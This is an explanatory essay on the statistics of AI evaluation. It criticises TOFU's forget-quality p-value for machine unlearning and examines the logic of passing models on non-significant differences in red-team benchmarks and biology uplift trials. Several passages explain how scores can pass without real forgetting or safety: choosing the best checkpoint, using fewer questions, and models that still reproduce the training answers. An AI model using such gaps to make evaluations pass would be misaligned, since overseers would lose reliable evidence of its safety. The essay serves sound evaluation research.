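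Lin, Lucas and Shmueli warned about this in *Too Big to Fail* (2013), a commentary on information systems research, where studies often have well over 10,000 observations. They surveyed papers and found that many relied on little more than a low p-value and the sign of an estimated effect.

In those papers, researchers hoped for a low p-value, so large samples made success too easy. With forget quality, a developer instead wants a high p-value, and each additional question makes it harder to get one unless the match is perfect. Writing ten times as many questions for TOFU would therefore make every imperfect method look worse, and a developer could get a better score by testing on fewer questions.

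The test uses only the questions in the forget set, at most 400, so the size of the full TOFU dataset does not justify keeping the cut-off at 0.05. One argument for that cut-off is that, with TOFU's 4,000 question-answer pairs, it detects meaningful differences without reacting to trivial ones. If the test did compare 4,000 truth ratios per model, the cut-off would reject any gap above about 0.03, much stricter than the limits of 0.30, 0.135 and 0.095 that apply in practice. The forget sets also differ tenfold in size, so an argument from sample size cannot support the same cut-off for all of them.

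The argument is right that a cut-off should separate meaningful differences from trivial ones, but the evaluator has to decide how large a gap is meaningful and then work out the cut-off. If a gap of 0.15 is meaningful, the cut-off would need to be about 0.022 with 200 questions and 0.00024 with 400. With 40 questions it would need to be 0.77, which would also fail 77% of perfectly matched models, so no cut-off can make a 40-question test reliable for a gap of that size.

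### If every method faces the same questions

Most leaderboards compare methods on one forget set at a time, so every method is tested on the same number of questions. Ranking single runs by forget quality therefore gives the same order as ranking them by D.

This defence also implies that some complaints about the p-value are really about D. In *CLEAR* (2024), a benchmark for unlearning in text and images, researchers trained ten models on growing portions of their data. They found that the p-value did not change steadily with the amount of data and switched to the Jensen–Shannon distance. If all ten models faced the same questions, the gap D must have changed just as unsteadily.

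But the defence covers only the order of single results. It stops working when someone calculates with the scores, and averaging over several runs is the most common calculation. Block and colleagues list the scores of five runs of each method on the 20-author set, which shows what can happen. Gradient difference scored 0.322 once, 0.002 once and below 0.0005 three times. The average is 0.065, just above the 0.05 threshold, although four of the five runs clearly failed. (The model's utility was zero in all five, including the one that passed.)

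IdkDPO, which trains a model to prefer answers such as "I don't know", was more consistent. Its five scores range from 0.005 to 0.030 and average 0.020, so it is well behind gradient difference on average forget quality. However, its average gap is smaller, at 0.109 compared with at least 0.126 for gradient difference. Averaging the p-values reversed the order of the two methods, with the number of questions fixed at 400. One lucky run can dominate an average of p-values because failed runs all have p-values close to zero.

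Combining forget quality with other measures causes a similar problem. *AI Engram* (2026) describes taking the harmonic mean of several unlearning scores, including forget quality. Suppose an evaluator takes the harmonic mean of a raw p-value and two other scores of 0.8. For a gap of 0.15, the result is 0.79 with 40 questions, 0.06 with 200 and 0.0007 with 400, so the two scores of 0.8 have little effect on the larger sets.

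*AI Engram* replaces any score below 10⁻¹⁰ with 10⁻¹⁰ to avoid division by zero in the harmonic mean. If the p-values were used in the mean unscaled, this floor would give the Llama-2-7B model that has forgotten nothing the same score as a completely separated one on the 10-author and 20-author sets, but not on the 2-author set.

An evaluator can avoid all of this by averaging or combining D, or by comparing the medians of several runs. Medians work because the same run is the median on either scale when the number of runs is odd.

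### Detectability as the goal

A more ambitious defence holds that the score should depend on n. On this view, the purpose of unlearning is to produce a model that nobody can tell apart from one that never saw the data. Small differences that nobody can detect do no harm, and how much a person can detect depends on how many questions they ask. Block and colleagues make the related practical argument that evaluators test whether they can distinguish two language models because the distance between the models over all possible inputs is impossible to compute.

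This is a reasonable goal, particularly for privacy, but the number of questions should then match what an attacker could ask. In TOFU, that number depends on how many authors the model has to forget. A request to delete 2 authors is judged as if the attacker would stop after 40 questions, and a request to delete 20 as if they would continue to 400. An attacker has no reason to behave like this. Someone with paid access to a model could ask thousands of questions about a single person, including many rewordings of the same one.

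An evaluator who cares about detectability could instead report how many questions an attacker would need. Setting p to 0.05 in the approximation gives

n ≈ ln(40) / D² ≈ 3.7 / D².

To have at least a roughly even chance of a significant result, an evaluator would need about 160 independent questions for a true gap of 0.15, about 1,500 for a gap of 0.05 and about 9,200 for a gap of 0.02. The evaluator could compare these numbers with a realistic limit on queries. Their accuracy would still depend on the estimate of D, so a 40-question test could not support a claim that an attacker needs thousands of queries.

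Even with a well-chosen n, the score would reflect only an attacker who uses the KS test on truth ratios, which requires a reference model and access to the model's probabilities. Other attacks may work better. Turani and colleagues tested five attacks that use a model's outputs to guess whether it saw an example in training. They measured how often each attack ranked a forgotten example above an unseen one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. Before unlearning, the rate was almost 100%. With GUARD-IT's gate active, it fell to about 25% for four of the five attacks, so an attacker who knew about the defence could reverse the rankings and be right about 75% of the time.

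## What else moves the score when the number of questions is fixed

Even on a fixed set of questions, forget quality can change for reasons unrelated to how much a model has forgotten. Some changes arise because the KS test makes assumptions that TOFU's data do not meet. Others come from the truth ratio and would remain even with a better test. The score also depends on which training run and which checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during unlearning) the developer measures.

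### Both models answer the same questions

The two-sample KS test assumes that the two sets of truth ratios are independent, but in TOFU the unlearned model and the reference model answer the same questions. On some questions, almost any model gives the wrong answers a relatively high probability, so both models will tend to have high truth ratios on them. These shared effects shift both cumulative curves in the same direction and largely cancel out of the gap between them. Chance gaps are therefore smaller than they would be with independent samples, and the p-value comes out too high.

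The size of the effect depends on how strongly the two models' results correlate. Let q be the share of truth ratios at or below some value x, and let r be the correlation between the two models in whether a question falls at or below x. If the models behave alike, the variance of the gap at x is

2q(1 − q)(1 − r) / n.

The KS test assumes that r is zero. If r is the same at every x, chance gaps shrink by a factor of √(1 − r), with these approximate results for models that behave alike:

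| Correlation r | Median score | Share of scores below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 5% |
| 0.25 | 0.68 | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 0.995 | under 0.001% |

Ignoring the pairing also makes real leaks harder to detect, because the gap must be larger than necessary to reach significance. In simulations with matched pairs, *Modified Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney tests of stochastic dominance* (2022) found that the power of three tests rose as the correlation within pairs increased from 0.25 to 0.75. An evaluator gets that benefit only from a test designed for pairs.

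*Differentially Private Kolmogorov-Smirnov-Type Tests* (2022) describes one such test. The test takes the difference between the two measurements in each pair, then compares the distribution of these differences with that of their negatives. This would suit many comparisons, but it could miss a failure that the ordinary KS test catches. In the earlier example of a model that remembers half the answers and overcorrects on the other half, the differences from the reference are −0.3 and +0.3 in equal numbers, so their distribution stays the same when the signs are reversed.

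A permutation test avoids this problem and still uses the gap D. The evaluator randomly swaps the two models' truth ratios within each question, recalculates D, and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which D is at least as large as the observed gap.

### TOFU's comparisons between reference models

Maini and colleagues' own sanity checks suggest that it matters which models are paired. They compared, in pairs, three Llama-2-7B reference models trained without 2, 10 and 20 of the authors. The p-values for the three pairs were 0.85, 0.94 and 0.97 on questions that both models had seen in training, and 0.77, 0.87 and 0.99 on questions that neither had seen.

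A calibrated test would spread the p-values of matching models evenly between 0 and 1, but Maini and colleagues took these high values as confirmation that the test recognises similar models. Six independent p-values from such a test would all be at least 0.77 only about once in 6,000 attempts. These six come from just three models, so they are not independent, and the real odds are less extreme. Still, their median is about 0.90, close to what a correlation of 0.5 would produce.

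This miscalibration helps anyone who uses the p-value as a score. If matching models reliably score above 0.75, a high score is stronger evidence of a match than a properly calibrated p-value could be. The miscalibration also changes how to read some close results. With a correlation of 0.5 in Kim and colleagues' single-run comparison, for example, models that behave alike would show a gap as large as the best competitor's only about 15% of the time, rather than over half the time. TULIP's lead would then mean somewhat more.

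The advantage depends on a correlation that TOFU does not measure and could differ between unlearning methods. The 0.05 threshold also loses its usual meaning, because the false alarm rate could be far below 5%. An evaluator who wants a score for identifying matching models would do better to use D itself.

### Questions come in groups of 20

TOFU has 20 questions about each author, and an unlearning method may erase one author thoroughly while leaving traces of another. The differences between the unlearned model and the reference would then be similar across an author's 20 questions. This similarity lowers the p-value, because the test treats the related questions as independent evidence.

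If these differences have a correlation of 0.1 within each author, the variance of the gap grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The largest forget set's 400 questions then provide about as much information as 138 independent ones, and the smallest set's 40 about as much as 14. A gap of 0.15 on the largest set scores 0.00024 when the questions are treated as independent, but should score about 0.09 with the correlation included.

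Pairing and grouping therefore have opposite effects on the variance. A pairing correlation of 0.5 halves it, and a correlation of only 0.05 within authors roughly doubles it again. Pairing seems to have had the larger effect in the comparisons between reference models, but no unlearning method had affected some authors more than others there. For an unlearned model, either effect could be larger.

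A permutation test can handle both problems if the evaluator swaps all 20 of an author's truth ratios together. The smallest forget set contains little evidence because its 2 authors can be swapped in only four ways. Swapping both gives the same gap as swapping neither, so the p-value can never fall below 0.5. The minimum is about 0.002 with 10 authors and about 0.000002 with 20.

Whether such a strict test is appropriate depends on the claim. A developer who only wants to know about two particular authors can treat the 40 questions as a sample of everything someone might ask about them. But for a claim that the method will work for the next person who requests deletion, the sample is only two people.

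### One training run stands for every reference model

TOFU uses a single reference model for each forget set. Another model trained on the same remaining authors with a different random seed would have slightly different truth ratios, so even a perfectly unlearned model would differ a little from the reference. This difference lowers the p-value, and the effect grows with the number of questions. At TOFU's sample sizes, a difference of 0.05 between seeds would probably have little effect on whether a method passes, but it could easily reorder the methods at the top of a leaderboard.

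Training a few more reference models takes little time if the models are small. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on TOFU in about ten minutes (*On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning*). *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a framework for comparing unlearning methods and metrics, trained 30 models of that size with the forget set and 30 without it.

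OpenUnlearning uses these pools to judge metrics, but an evaluator could use the second pool to judge an unlearned model. The 30 reference models give 435 pairwise gaps, which show how far apart models are when none has seen the forget set. If the unlearned model's average gap from the others exceeded that of every reference model, this would happen by chance about once in 31 times. The calculation doesn't assume that the questions are independent, because every model answers the same ones.

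### Ten models trained on growing shares of the data

*CLEAR* tested whether the p-value tracks a known difference between models. It split its dataset at random into ten equal parts and trained ten models, the first on one part, the second on that part plus another, and so on up to the tenth, which was trained on everything. It then compared each model's truth ratios with those of the tenth. A good measure of similarity should improve steadily as the two models share more of their training data.

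The Jensen–Shannon and Wasserstein distances changed steadily as models were trained on more of the data, but the p-value was the same for the models trained on 10% and 20% and was out of order around 60% and 80%.

If every comparison used the same number of questions, a change in the score must come from the gap itself, D, or from noise in the models, not from the conversion to a p-value. D is the gap at the single point where the two curves are furthest apart, so a few questions near that point can change it. D also misses some real changes. *Some notes on biasedness and unbiasedness of two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test* (2011) points out that stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change the test's result, as long as the values stay in the same order. If a truth ratio falls from 0.8 to 0.6 and none of the other model's ratios lie in between, D stays the same. The Wasserstein distance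 does change, because it depends on how far values would have to move to make the distributions match.

Ties are also to be expected, because D can only change in steps of one question. In CLEAR's text-only results with Llama-2-7B, four methods tie at a log forget quality of −4.92. One of them trains the model to answer "I don't know", and it lowered a combined measure of knowledge about the forget set from 0.42 to 0.24, the reference model's value. The measure stayed at 0.42 for the other three. Forget quality did not distinguish the method that changed the model's answers from the three that apparently changed them very little.

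Having only one model for each share of the data weakens the evidence from the ten-model experiment, because chance differences between training runs could have put two neighbouring results out of order. Repeating the experiment with several seeds would show whether D is unsteady or the other two distances did better by chance.

### What the truth ratio misses

Even a perfect test of the truth ratio is limited by how good the truth ratio itself is. It is very good at telling apart models that have and haven't seen the forget set. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) compared 20 metrics on two pools of 30 models, one trained with the forget set and one without. The truth ratio scored 0.947, where 1 means perfect separation of the pools and 0.5 means no better than chance.

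Forget quality is also low for some superficial fixes. As a control for GUARD-IT, Turani and colleagues built a version that adds an instruction to refuse whenever a question concerns the forget set. The instruction left the model's preference for the right answers largely intact, and forget quality was only 0.003 on the 2-author set and 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ on the 10-author set.

However, none of the models in the two pools had gone through unlearning, which can change truth ratios without removing knowledge. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* also trained 150 unlearned models for one more pass over the forget set. A metric does badly on this test if, by its readings, an unlearned model regains the knowledge faster than a reference model would acquire it. The truth ratio scored 0.234 out of 1, which suggests it had missed knowledge still in the models.

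*Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* gives a more direct example. Its researchers used gradient ascent to make an 8-billion-parameter Llama model forget 2 authors. Forget quality rose from −20.73 to −5.03 on a log scale, a large apparent improvement. Yet when asked what the parents of one forgotten author, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, did for a living, the model still gave the training answer word for word, saying they were a florist and a game developer.

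TOFU's use of paraphrases explains this. The unlearned model gave the paraphrased answers about the same probability as the reference model did, but it still gave the original answers a very high probability. When the researchers calculated forget quality with the original answers instead, it fell to −31.05, which is lower than the model's score before unlearning with the usual paraphrased answers. The two scores use different answers, so the lower one does not mean that the model had learned more. Forget quality dropped similarly on the 20-author set.

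Paraphrases are meant to catch a model that no longer produces the original sentence but still retains the fact. This model instead retained the sentence but lost some of its ability to recognise the fact in other words. Any distance between distributions of paraphrased truth ratios would miss this too. An evaluator could calculate the score with both the original and the paraphrased answers and report the worse result, although the paper argues that even a wider range of fixed answers would miss some phrasings.

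The model in this example clearly fails TOFU's test at the 0.05 threshold, since a log p-value of −5.03 means a p-value below 0.01 whether the logarithm is natural or base ten. The test therefore gives the right answer here if it is used only to reject bad models. The mistake is to treat the rise from −20.73 to −5.03 as a measure of how much the model forgot.

### Gibberish that passes

Maini and colleagues acknowledge that a model producing gibberish can get a high forget quality. Such a model may assign similar, very low probabilities to right and wrong answers, so its truth ratios can resemble those of a model that never learned the facts. When asked about an author's next career steps, one of their unlearned models began a plausible sentence and then repeated the word "running".

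The paper suggests that even a model with random weights could pass, and one of its sanity checks required such a model to get a high p-value on the forget sets. Instead, the model's p-values against the three reference models were 0.0005, 3 × 10⁻¹³ and 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ as the forget set grew from 2 to 20 authors. The paper nevertheless says that its tables "confirm all of our expectations".

It is reassuring in one way that the random model failed the test. Its truth ratios should be bunched close to 1, while a trained reference model's ratios are more spread out, and the KS test can detect that difference. But the model that had learned all the authors and forgotten none scored about the same as the random one, and exactly the same on the 2-author set. A low forget quality therefore shows that a model differs from the reference, but not whether it has learned all the authors or none of them.

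A model with more selective damage can pass the test. In Turani and colleagues' experiments, PDU passed with a score of 0.58, but a classifier that rates coherence gave that model's answers about the forgotten authors 0.42 out of 1, compared with 0.90 before unlearning and 0.84 for GUARD-IT.

Model utility often exposes models that produce gibberish, as Maini and colleagues argue it will. In earlier experiments, for example, some models' utility fell to zero. But utility leaves out the forget set, so it cannot detect a model that becomes incoherent only when asked about the forgotten authors. PDU's utility was 0.64, barely below the 0.67 measured before unlearning. Turani and colleagues caught the problem because they also scored the text of its answers about those authors.

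Utility can mislead in another way. Kim and colleagues object that unlearning shifts the probabilities of retained answers, which can raise the utility score even if the answers stay the same or get worse. They cite a Llama model whose utility rose from 0.627 to 0.690 after unlearning, although unlearning should only remove information. In their experiments, they calculate utility from the generated answers alone. Pairing forget quality with utility is still much better than using either alone, but an evaluator also needs to read, or automatically score, what the model writes about the forget set.

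### Different training seeds

Unlearning starts from a model that has learned the forget set, and that model comes from one random training run. Lanyon and colleagues trained five such models on TOFU with different seeds, then ran each unlearning method once on each model with the 2-author forget set. For some methods, including gradient ascent, the forget quality scores covered nearly the full possible range.

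The shape of the p-value scale makes such swings more likely. With 40 questions, a gap of 4 questions scores 0.99 and a gap of 12 scores 0.054, so a change of seed that moves the gap by 8 questions can take a method from an almost perfect score to nearly failing. *Revisiting the Past* (2025), which presents an unlearning method that uses earlier model checkpoints, moved forget quality to an appendix because the score was "highly sensitive" and often too low for clear comparisons.

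Many papers do repeat their experiments, but they often rerun the unlearning method on the same starting model. Lanyon and colleagues show why this may not help. If a developer trains I models and runs unlearning J times on each, the variance of the average result is

(1/I) × (V_train + V_unlearn / J),

where V_train is the variance due to the training seed and V_unlearn is the variance due to the unlearning seed. More unlearning runs reduce only the second term.

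They measured the variance from both the training seed and the unlearning run in image classifiers, using 75 training seeds with ten unlearning runs each. For one method, UNSIR, the variance in accuracy on the forgotten class averaged 38.6 squared percentage points from the training seed and 22.9 from the unlearning run. With ten unlearning runs on one model, the mean accuracy would have a standard deviation of about 6.4 points, and unlimited runs would reduce it only to 6.2. With one run on each of ten models, it would be 2.5.

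Scores vary between seeds much more in some studies than in others. *SUPREME* (2026), a framework for evaluating image unlearning, found that a single seed could differ from the average of ten by tens of percentage points. In its worst cases the standard deviation was 34 to 38 points, although each seed also changed which images the model had to forget. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* tested its method, EASE, with three training seeds on TOFU, and the standard deviation of its aggregate score never exceeded 0.010. Three seeds are few, and an aggregate can hide swings in its components, but some methods are probably much more stable than others, and a reader can't tell which from a single run.

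### Choosing the best checkpoint

Forget quality can also rise and then fall during unlearning, as it did with two of the methods in the TOFU paper. A developer who saves the model after every pass can pick the version with the highest score.

Picking the best-scoring checkpoint makes the method look better even if no checkpoint is really better than the others. If each of five checkpoints independently had a 10% chance of passing at the 0.05 threshold, at least one would pass 41% of the time. If all five matched the reference and their p-values were calibrated and independent, the highest p-value would average 0.83. Checkpoints from the same run resemble one another, so the real gain is usually smaller. But developers may also search over learning rates, layers and other settings, which gives them many more chances to pass.

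Some of the improvement from such a search is real, since better settings can produce a better model. But the same questions and reference model are used both to select the checkpoint and to compute its published score. Part of the score therefore reflects how well the checkpoint happens to fit that one reference model, including quirks that another seed would not reproduce.

Maini and colleagues limit the problem by plotting each method's whole path rather than only its best point. Turani and colleagues use one set of rules to choose most of GUARD-IT's settings and keep more heavily tuned versions out of their main tables. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the 2-author set, the extra tuning raised their combined score for forgetting and utility from 0.58 to 0.64. A developer can tune on forget quality with one group of authors and one reference model, then report the gap on different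 authors with a reference model trained from a new seed.

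## Passing a model because no significant difference was found

Under TOFU's 0.05 threshold, an unlearned model passes if the test finds no significant difference from the reference. Evaluators reason the same way about harmful answers and dangerous capabilities, where a wrong pass can do more damage. They compare a new model to an old one, or people with AI help to people without it, and treat the lack of a significant difference as a sign that the model adds no danger.

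### The missing premise

Written out, the argument runs as follows:

1. Evaluators tested whether the new model is more dangerous than the old one.
2. They found no statistically significant difference.
3. Therefore, the new model is no more dangerous than the old one.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because both premises would also hold for a test too small to detect anything. The argument also needs the premise that the test would very probably have given a significant result if the new model were more dangerous by an amount that matters. This is a claim about the test's power, which nobody can check until someone specifies what amount matters. Even with this premise, the evaluators can conclude only that any increase in danger is probably smaller than that amount.

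Altman and Bland (1995) made the point to doctors in a one-page note, *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*. They objected to calling a trial "negative" when it had only failed to reach significance. One example was a review of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs given after a heart attack. Only five found a significant effect, but all 24 together showed that the drugs cut deaths by 22%. Doctors were slow to appreciate the treatment because most of the trials, taken individually, seemed to show no effect.

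Their title can mislead in the other direction, since a non-significant result is some evidence of absence. Its strength depends on how much more often a harmless model would produce it than a dangerous one:

P(not significant | no difference) / P(not significant | difference) = (1 − significance level) / (1 − power).

At the 0.05 level with 80% power, a pass is 4.75 times as likely (0.95/0.20) if the models are the same as if they differ by the amount assumed in the power calculation. This ratio rises to 19 with 95% power and falls to 1.1 with 15% power, at which point a pass provides almost no evidence that the models are the same.

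This practice also makes a model more likely to pass when the test is weaker. Suppose model A, with a true failure rate of 4%, is meant to replace model B, with a rate of 2%. A test with 400 prompts per model would miss the difference 62% of the time, compared with about 88% for 100 prompts and about 9% for 1,600. Noisy scoring also makes the difference harder to detect. If the automatic judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers, the chance of detecting the difference with 400 prompts drops from 38% to about 17%.

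A company that recruits too few patients for a drug trial is less likely to show that its treatment works. A safety test that passes a model when no significant difference is found reverses this incentive. Prompts, graders and volunteers all cost money, and a developer that uses fewer of them to save money is more likely to pass, even if it isn't trying to cheat.

### How often red-team benchmarks would miss a doubling of harm

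In July 2026 Kaur used 8,000 simulated comparisons per setting to estimate the power of eight evaluation suites to detect a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. A safety evaluator would worry about a rise from 0.5% to 1%, and the power to detect that is the same because it only swaps the two models. The last column below applies the ratio above for a reader who starts out thinking the new model's harm rate is equally likely to have doubled or stayed the same.

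| Suite | Prompts per model | Power | Chance that the rate has doubled, after a non-significant result |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% | 47% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% | 46% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% | 45% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 59.3% | 30% |
| Size needed for 80% power | 3,679 | 80% | 17% |

A reader would learn almost nothing from a pass on any of the three smaller suites. A pass on SafetyBench would change the estimate noticeably, but the test would still miss a doubling about 41% of the time. The figure of 3,679 prompts is for a one-sided test, which checks only for a change in the expected direction. A two-sided test would need 4,670.

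These figures reflect the benchmarks' sample sizes, not their quality. XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless requests that a model should not refuse, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, so neither directly measures how often a model does harm. Kaur puts all eight suites on the same scale because developers cite them in support of similar claims about deployment. Kaur also assumes the harm rates, since published estimates for leading models are scarce. If models fail 8% of the time in a category, half of the suites have adequate power to detect a halving of that rate. The simulations also treat all results as independent. A paired test on shared prompts could have more power, while families of similar prompts would reduce it.

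Kaur also argues that benchmarks still have value, because putting an upper bound on one model's failure rate takes far less data than comparing two models. Several suites that are too small for the comparison are large enough for a useful bound. A developer who reports only that two models did not differ significantly has therefore chosen the analysis for which the benchmark is least suited.

### Trials of AI help in biology

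Some of the most consequential null results come from uplift trials, which measure how much AI improves people's performance. In biology, researchers give one group a language model and internet access, give another group only internet access, and compare how well they do on tasks relevant to biological weapons. Developers and governments use these trials to judge whether a model needs stronger safeguards.

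An early example is *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), from the research organisation RAND. It compared 12 teams of three people, who had seven weeks to plan a fictional attack. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two language models. Experts rated the plans from 1 to 9. Teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average (p = 0.64).

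The results section gives no confidence interval for this difference, but the report lists every team's score. A standard calculation from those scores, allowing for unequal variances, gives a 95% interval from about −1.25 to 0.80 points, so the data are compatible with a loss of more than a point or a gain of nearly one. For one of the two models alone, the estimated gain was 0.12 points, with an interval from about −1.8 to 2.0, so the data do not rule out a fairly large benefit.

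Mouton and colleagues say that their sample could have detected a change of about 1.0 point. But that is roughly the smallest *observed* difference that would have been significant. If the true difference were 1.0, they would have detected it only about half the time, and 80% power would have required a true difference of about 1.4. Much of the noise came from differences in team members' skill and approach, which seemed to affect the results more than the models did. They want future studies to remove some of that variation and use more teams.

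In their key findings, they write that planning such an attack is beyond what the models of summer 2023 could assist with, and cite the lack of a significant difference in support. Near the end, they write that the results "did not and could not disprove the existence of risk". The test supports only the later statement, but they had other evidence for the first, including chat logs in which they found no critical help from the models. Also, the teams with only the internet averaged 3.5 out of 9, so even a gain of 0.8 would have left the typical plan with serious flaws.

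OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger study from the same month. The participants were 50 biology experts with doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. With GPT-4, accuracy rose by 0.88 points out of 10 for experts and 0.25 for students, and completeness rose by 0.82 and 0.41.

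None of these gains was significant after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests to limit false alarms. But OpenAI says in a footnote that the difference in accuracy would have been significant if it had assessed only total accuracy. So the verdict depended on how many other things the researchers measured. If they corrected for all 50 combinations of five outcomes, five tasks and two groups, the cut-off fell from 0.05 to 0.001. With 25 people in each arm, the true difference needed for 80% power would then rise from about 0.7 to 1.2 standard deviations.

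The footnote also gives a rough idea of the interval. If the footnote refers to the experts' gain of 0.88 points, a significant result in a one-sided test at the 0.05 level means that the 90% interval starts above zero. The interval is symmetric around the estimate, so it must end below about 1.8 points. Correcting for 50 comparisons would widen it at both ends, so that it included zero but also larger gains than before. The correction would therefore make it harder to rule out a large benefit from AI, as well as harder to claim any benefit.

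OpenAI concluded that the study was inconclusive, that GPT-4 gives "at most a mild uplift", and that access to the model may help experts find dangerous information. It acknowledged that with 100 participants it could detect only very large effects. It also argued that conventional statistics are designed to avoid false positives, while a false negative may be much more harmful in an evaluation of danger. The researchers could not say how large a gain would be dangerous, and passing a model because no significant difference was found requires knowing that amount.

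Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that both organisations may have overstated their results. The complaint about the RAND study was that it examined only planning, while its publicity referred to the risk of an attack in general. A larger sample would not have answered this objection, because it concerns the scope of the tasks. "At most" is also too strong on statistical grounds, because the interval for the experts' gain may extend to twice the estimate.

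### The 2026 laboratory trial

The largest trial so far tested practical work rather than written answers. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use the internet with or without leading language models during eight weeks of laboratory work. The preregistered main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with access to the models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The one-sided p-value was 0.759.

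The success rate with AI help was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. AI help might therefore have cut the success rate by about three quarters or multiplied it by 2.6. The same counts give an interval for the difference between the two rates from about 10 percentage points worse with AI help to 7 points better.

The trial ruled out the expected effect as an absolute difference but not as a ratio. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and a survey of experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. The trial excludes absolute gains of that size (22 and 15 percentage points). But both pairs of rates also imply that AI help slightly more than doubles the success rate, and the interval for the ratio still allows that. The result offers some reassurance to someone who cares about how many novices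 could complete the work. It is much weaker evidence for someone who assumes that few novices would succeed anyway and wants to know whether AI multiplies their number.

Hong and colleagues conclude that the models "did not substantially increase" completion but were associated with a modest benefit. The first claim is justified only if a 2.6-fold increase would not be substantial. They call the trial underpowered because so few people in either group succeeded. Using the success rate observed without AI, they calculate that the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% to detect a tripling. Even with a one-sided test, they would have needed at least 250 people per group for 80% power to detect a doubling of the success rate from 6.6%.

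The researchers also looked for evidence that the main test could not take into account. They pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI help made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI help were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. These 22 results are not independent, because the steps involve the same people and depend on each other. The researchers also chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished. Even so, this evidence is a reason not to summarise the trial as "no effect". Active Site, which ran the trial, likewise warns in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that the intervals are wide.

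The null result surprised most experts and forecasters and led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat, according to a member of the trial team writing for the evaluation organisation METR (2026). That response is reasonable, since the trial contradicted the large absolute gains they had expected. The team member also cautions that such trials may underestimate what people could do with more practice or better tools. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that forecasts of biological risk moved closer together after the forecasters saw the results. But they also saw each other's predictions, so the trial may not have caused all of the agreement.

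It would be a mistake to conclude that there is no difference because none of the three studies found a significant one. Only 5 of the 24 heart attack trials that Altman and Bland discuss found a significant effect, even though the treatment worked. The three uplift studies measured different things, with models from 2023 to mid-2025, so nobody can simply average their results. But all three intervals include gains that a cautious evaluator might consider important.

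### Unlearning methods called interchangeable

Researchers also use non-significant results to declare that methods are equally good. In *RULER*, Cosma and Finke (2026) tested whether unlearning leaves traces inside a model even when its outputs look right. Their main experiments used small neural networks trained on ten tabular datasets. For each forgotten record, they measured how similar its internal representation was in the unlearned model and the reference model. They averaged these similarities and subtracted the typical similarity for records that both models had seen. A result of zero is a match, and a negative result suggests that unlearning left a trace.

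They ran 24 tests, comparing each pair of four unlearning methods on four measures. After correcting for multiple comparisons, they found no significant difference between any two methods in the traces left, in a second measure of internal representations, or in how well an attack could guess which records had been in the training data. They concluded that the methods are "interchangeable" on the representation measures and that the traces are a property of the unlearning task rather than of any algorithm.

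The averages do not look interchangeable. When the methods had to forget 1% of the records, the average gap was about six times as large for NegGrad+ (−0.0047) as for gradient ascent (−0.0008). This may be chance, but the tests had little power to detect a real difference. The reported p-values suggest that each test compared ten pairs of numbers, one for each dataset. If so, the lowest possible p-value was 0.002. Four of the 24 tests reached significance, all of them on accuracy for the retained data. Under the correction used, a fifth test would have needed a p-value of about 0.01 or less, so one method would have had to beat the other on nearly every dataset.

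There is better support for the part of the conclusion that says all the methods have a problem. All four methods left a gap in the same direction at every size of forget set, and so did a fifth method that works differently. That is good evidence of a problem in each, but not that the problem is equally bad. Cosma and Finke are more careful elsewhere in the paper. The gap for gradient ascent was not significant on the two smaller forget sets (p = 0.136 and 0.064), but they point out that its direction was consistent and do not conclude that the method left no trace. To call two methods interchangeable, they would have needed an equivalence test.

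### Power calculated from the observed effect

An evaluator who has found no significant difference may try to show afterwards that the test would probably have detected a real one, by calculating its power from the same data. The usual method is to assume that the observed difference is the true one and work out how often the test would detect it. Hoenig and Heisey (2001) showed in *The Abuse of Power* that this "observed power" adds no information, because it is the p-value in another form.

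Suppose a test rejects the null hypothesis when the observed difference is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the p-value is exactly 0.05, the observed difference is exactly at that cut-off. If the true difference were that size, about half of repeated studies would reach the cut-off, so observed power is about 50%. Observed power always falls as the p-value rises, to 47% at a p-value of 0.06 and 5% at 0.9. Every non-significant result therefore has an observed power below about 50%, however large the study was.

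Observed power rises as the p-value falls. If high observed power made a non-significant result more reassuring, a p-value of 0.06 would be better evidence of no difference than a p-value of 0.9, which is absurd. In the laboratory trial, people with AI help did slightly worse than people without it, so the observed power of the one-sided test to detect a benefit is about 2%. That figure doesn't measure the trial's chance of detecting a benefit large enough to matter.

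Hong and colleagues also calculated their figures of 36% and 73% after the trial, but they used the observed success rate without AI and chose the effects themselves, a doubling or tripling of the odds. A reader can learn from these figures which effects the trial was likely to miss. Hoenig and Heisey would still recommend the confidence interval, which uses all the data and directly shows which effects are compatible with them. Tripling the odds would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 17%, which is at the upper end of the interval. Doubling them would have raised it to about 12%, which is well inside the interval.

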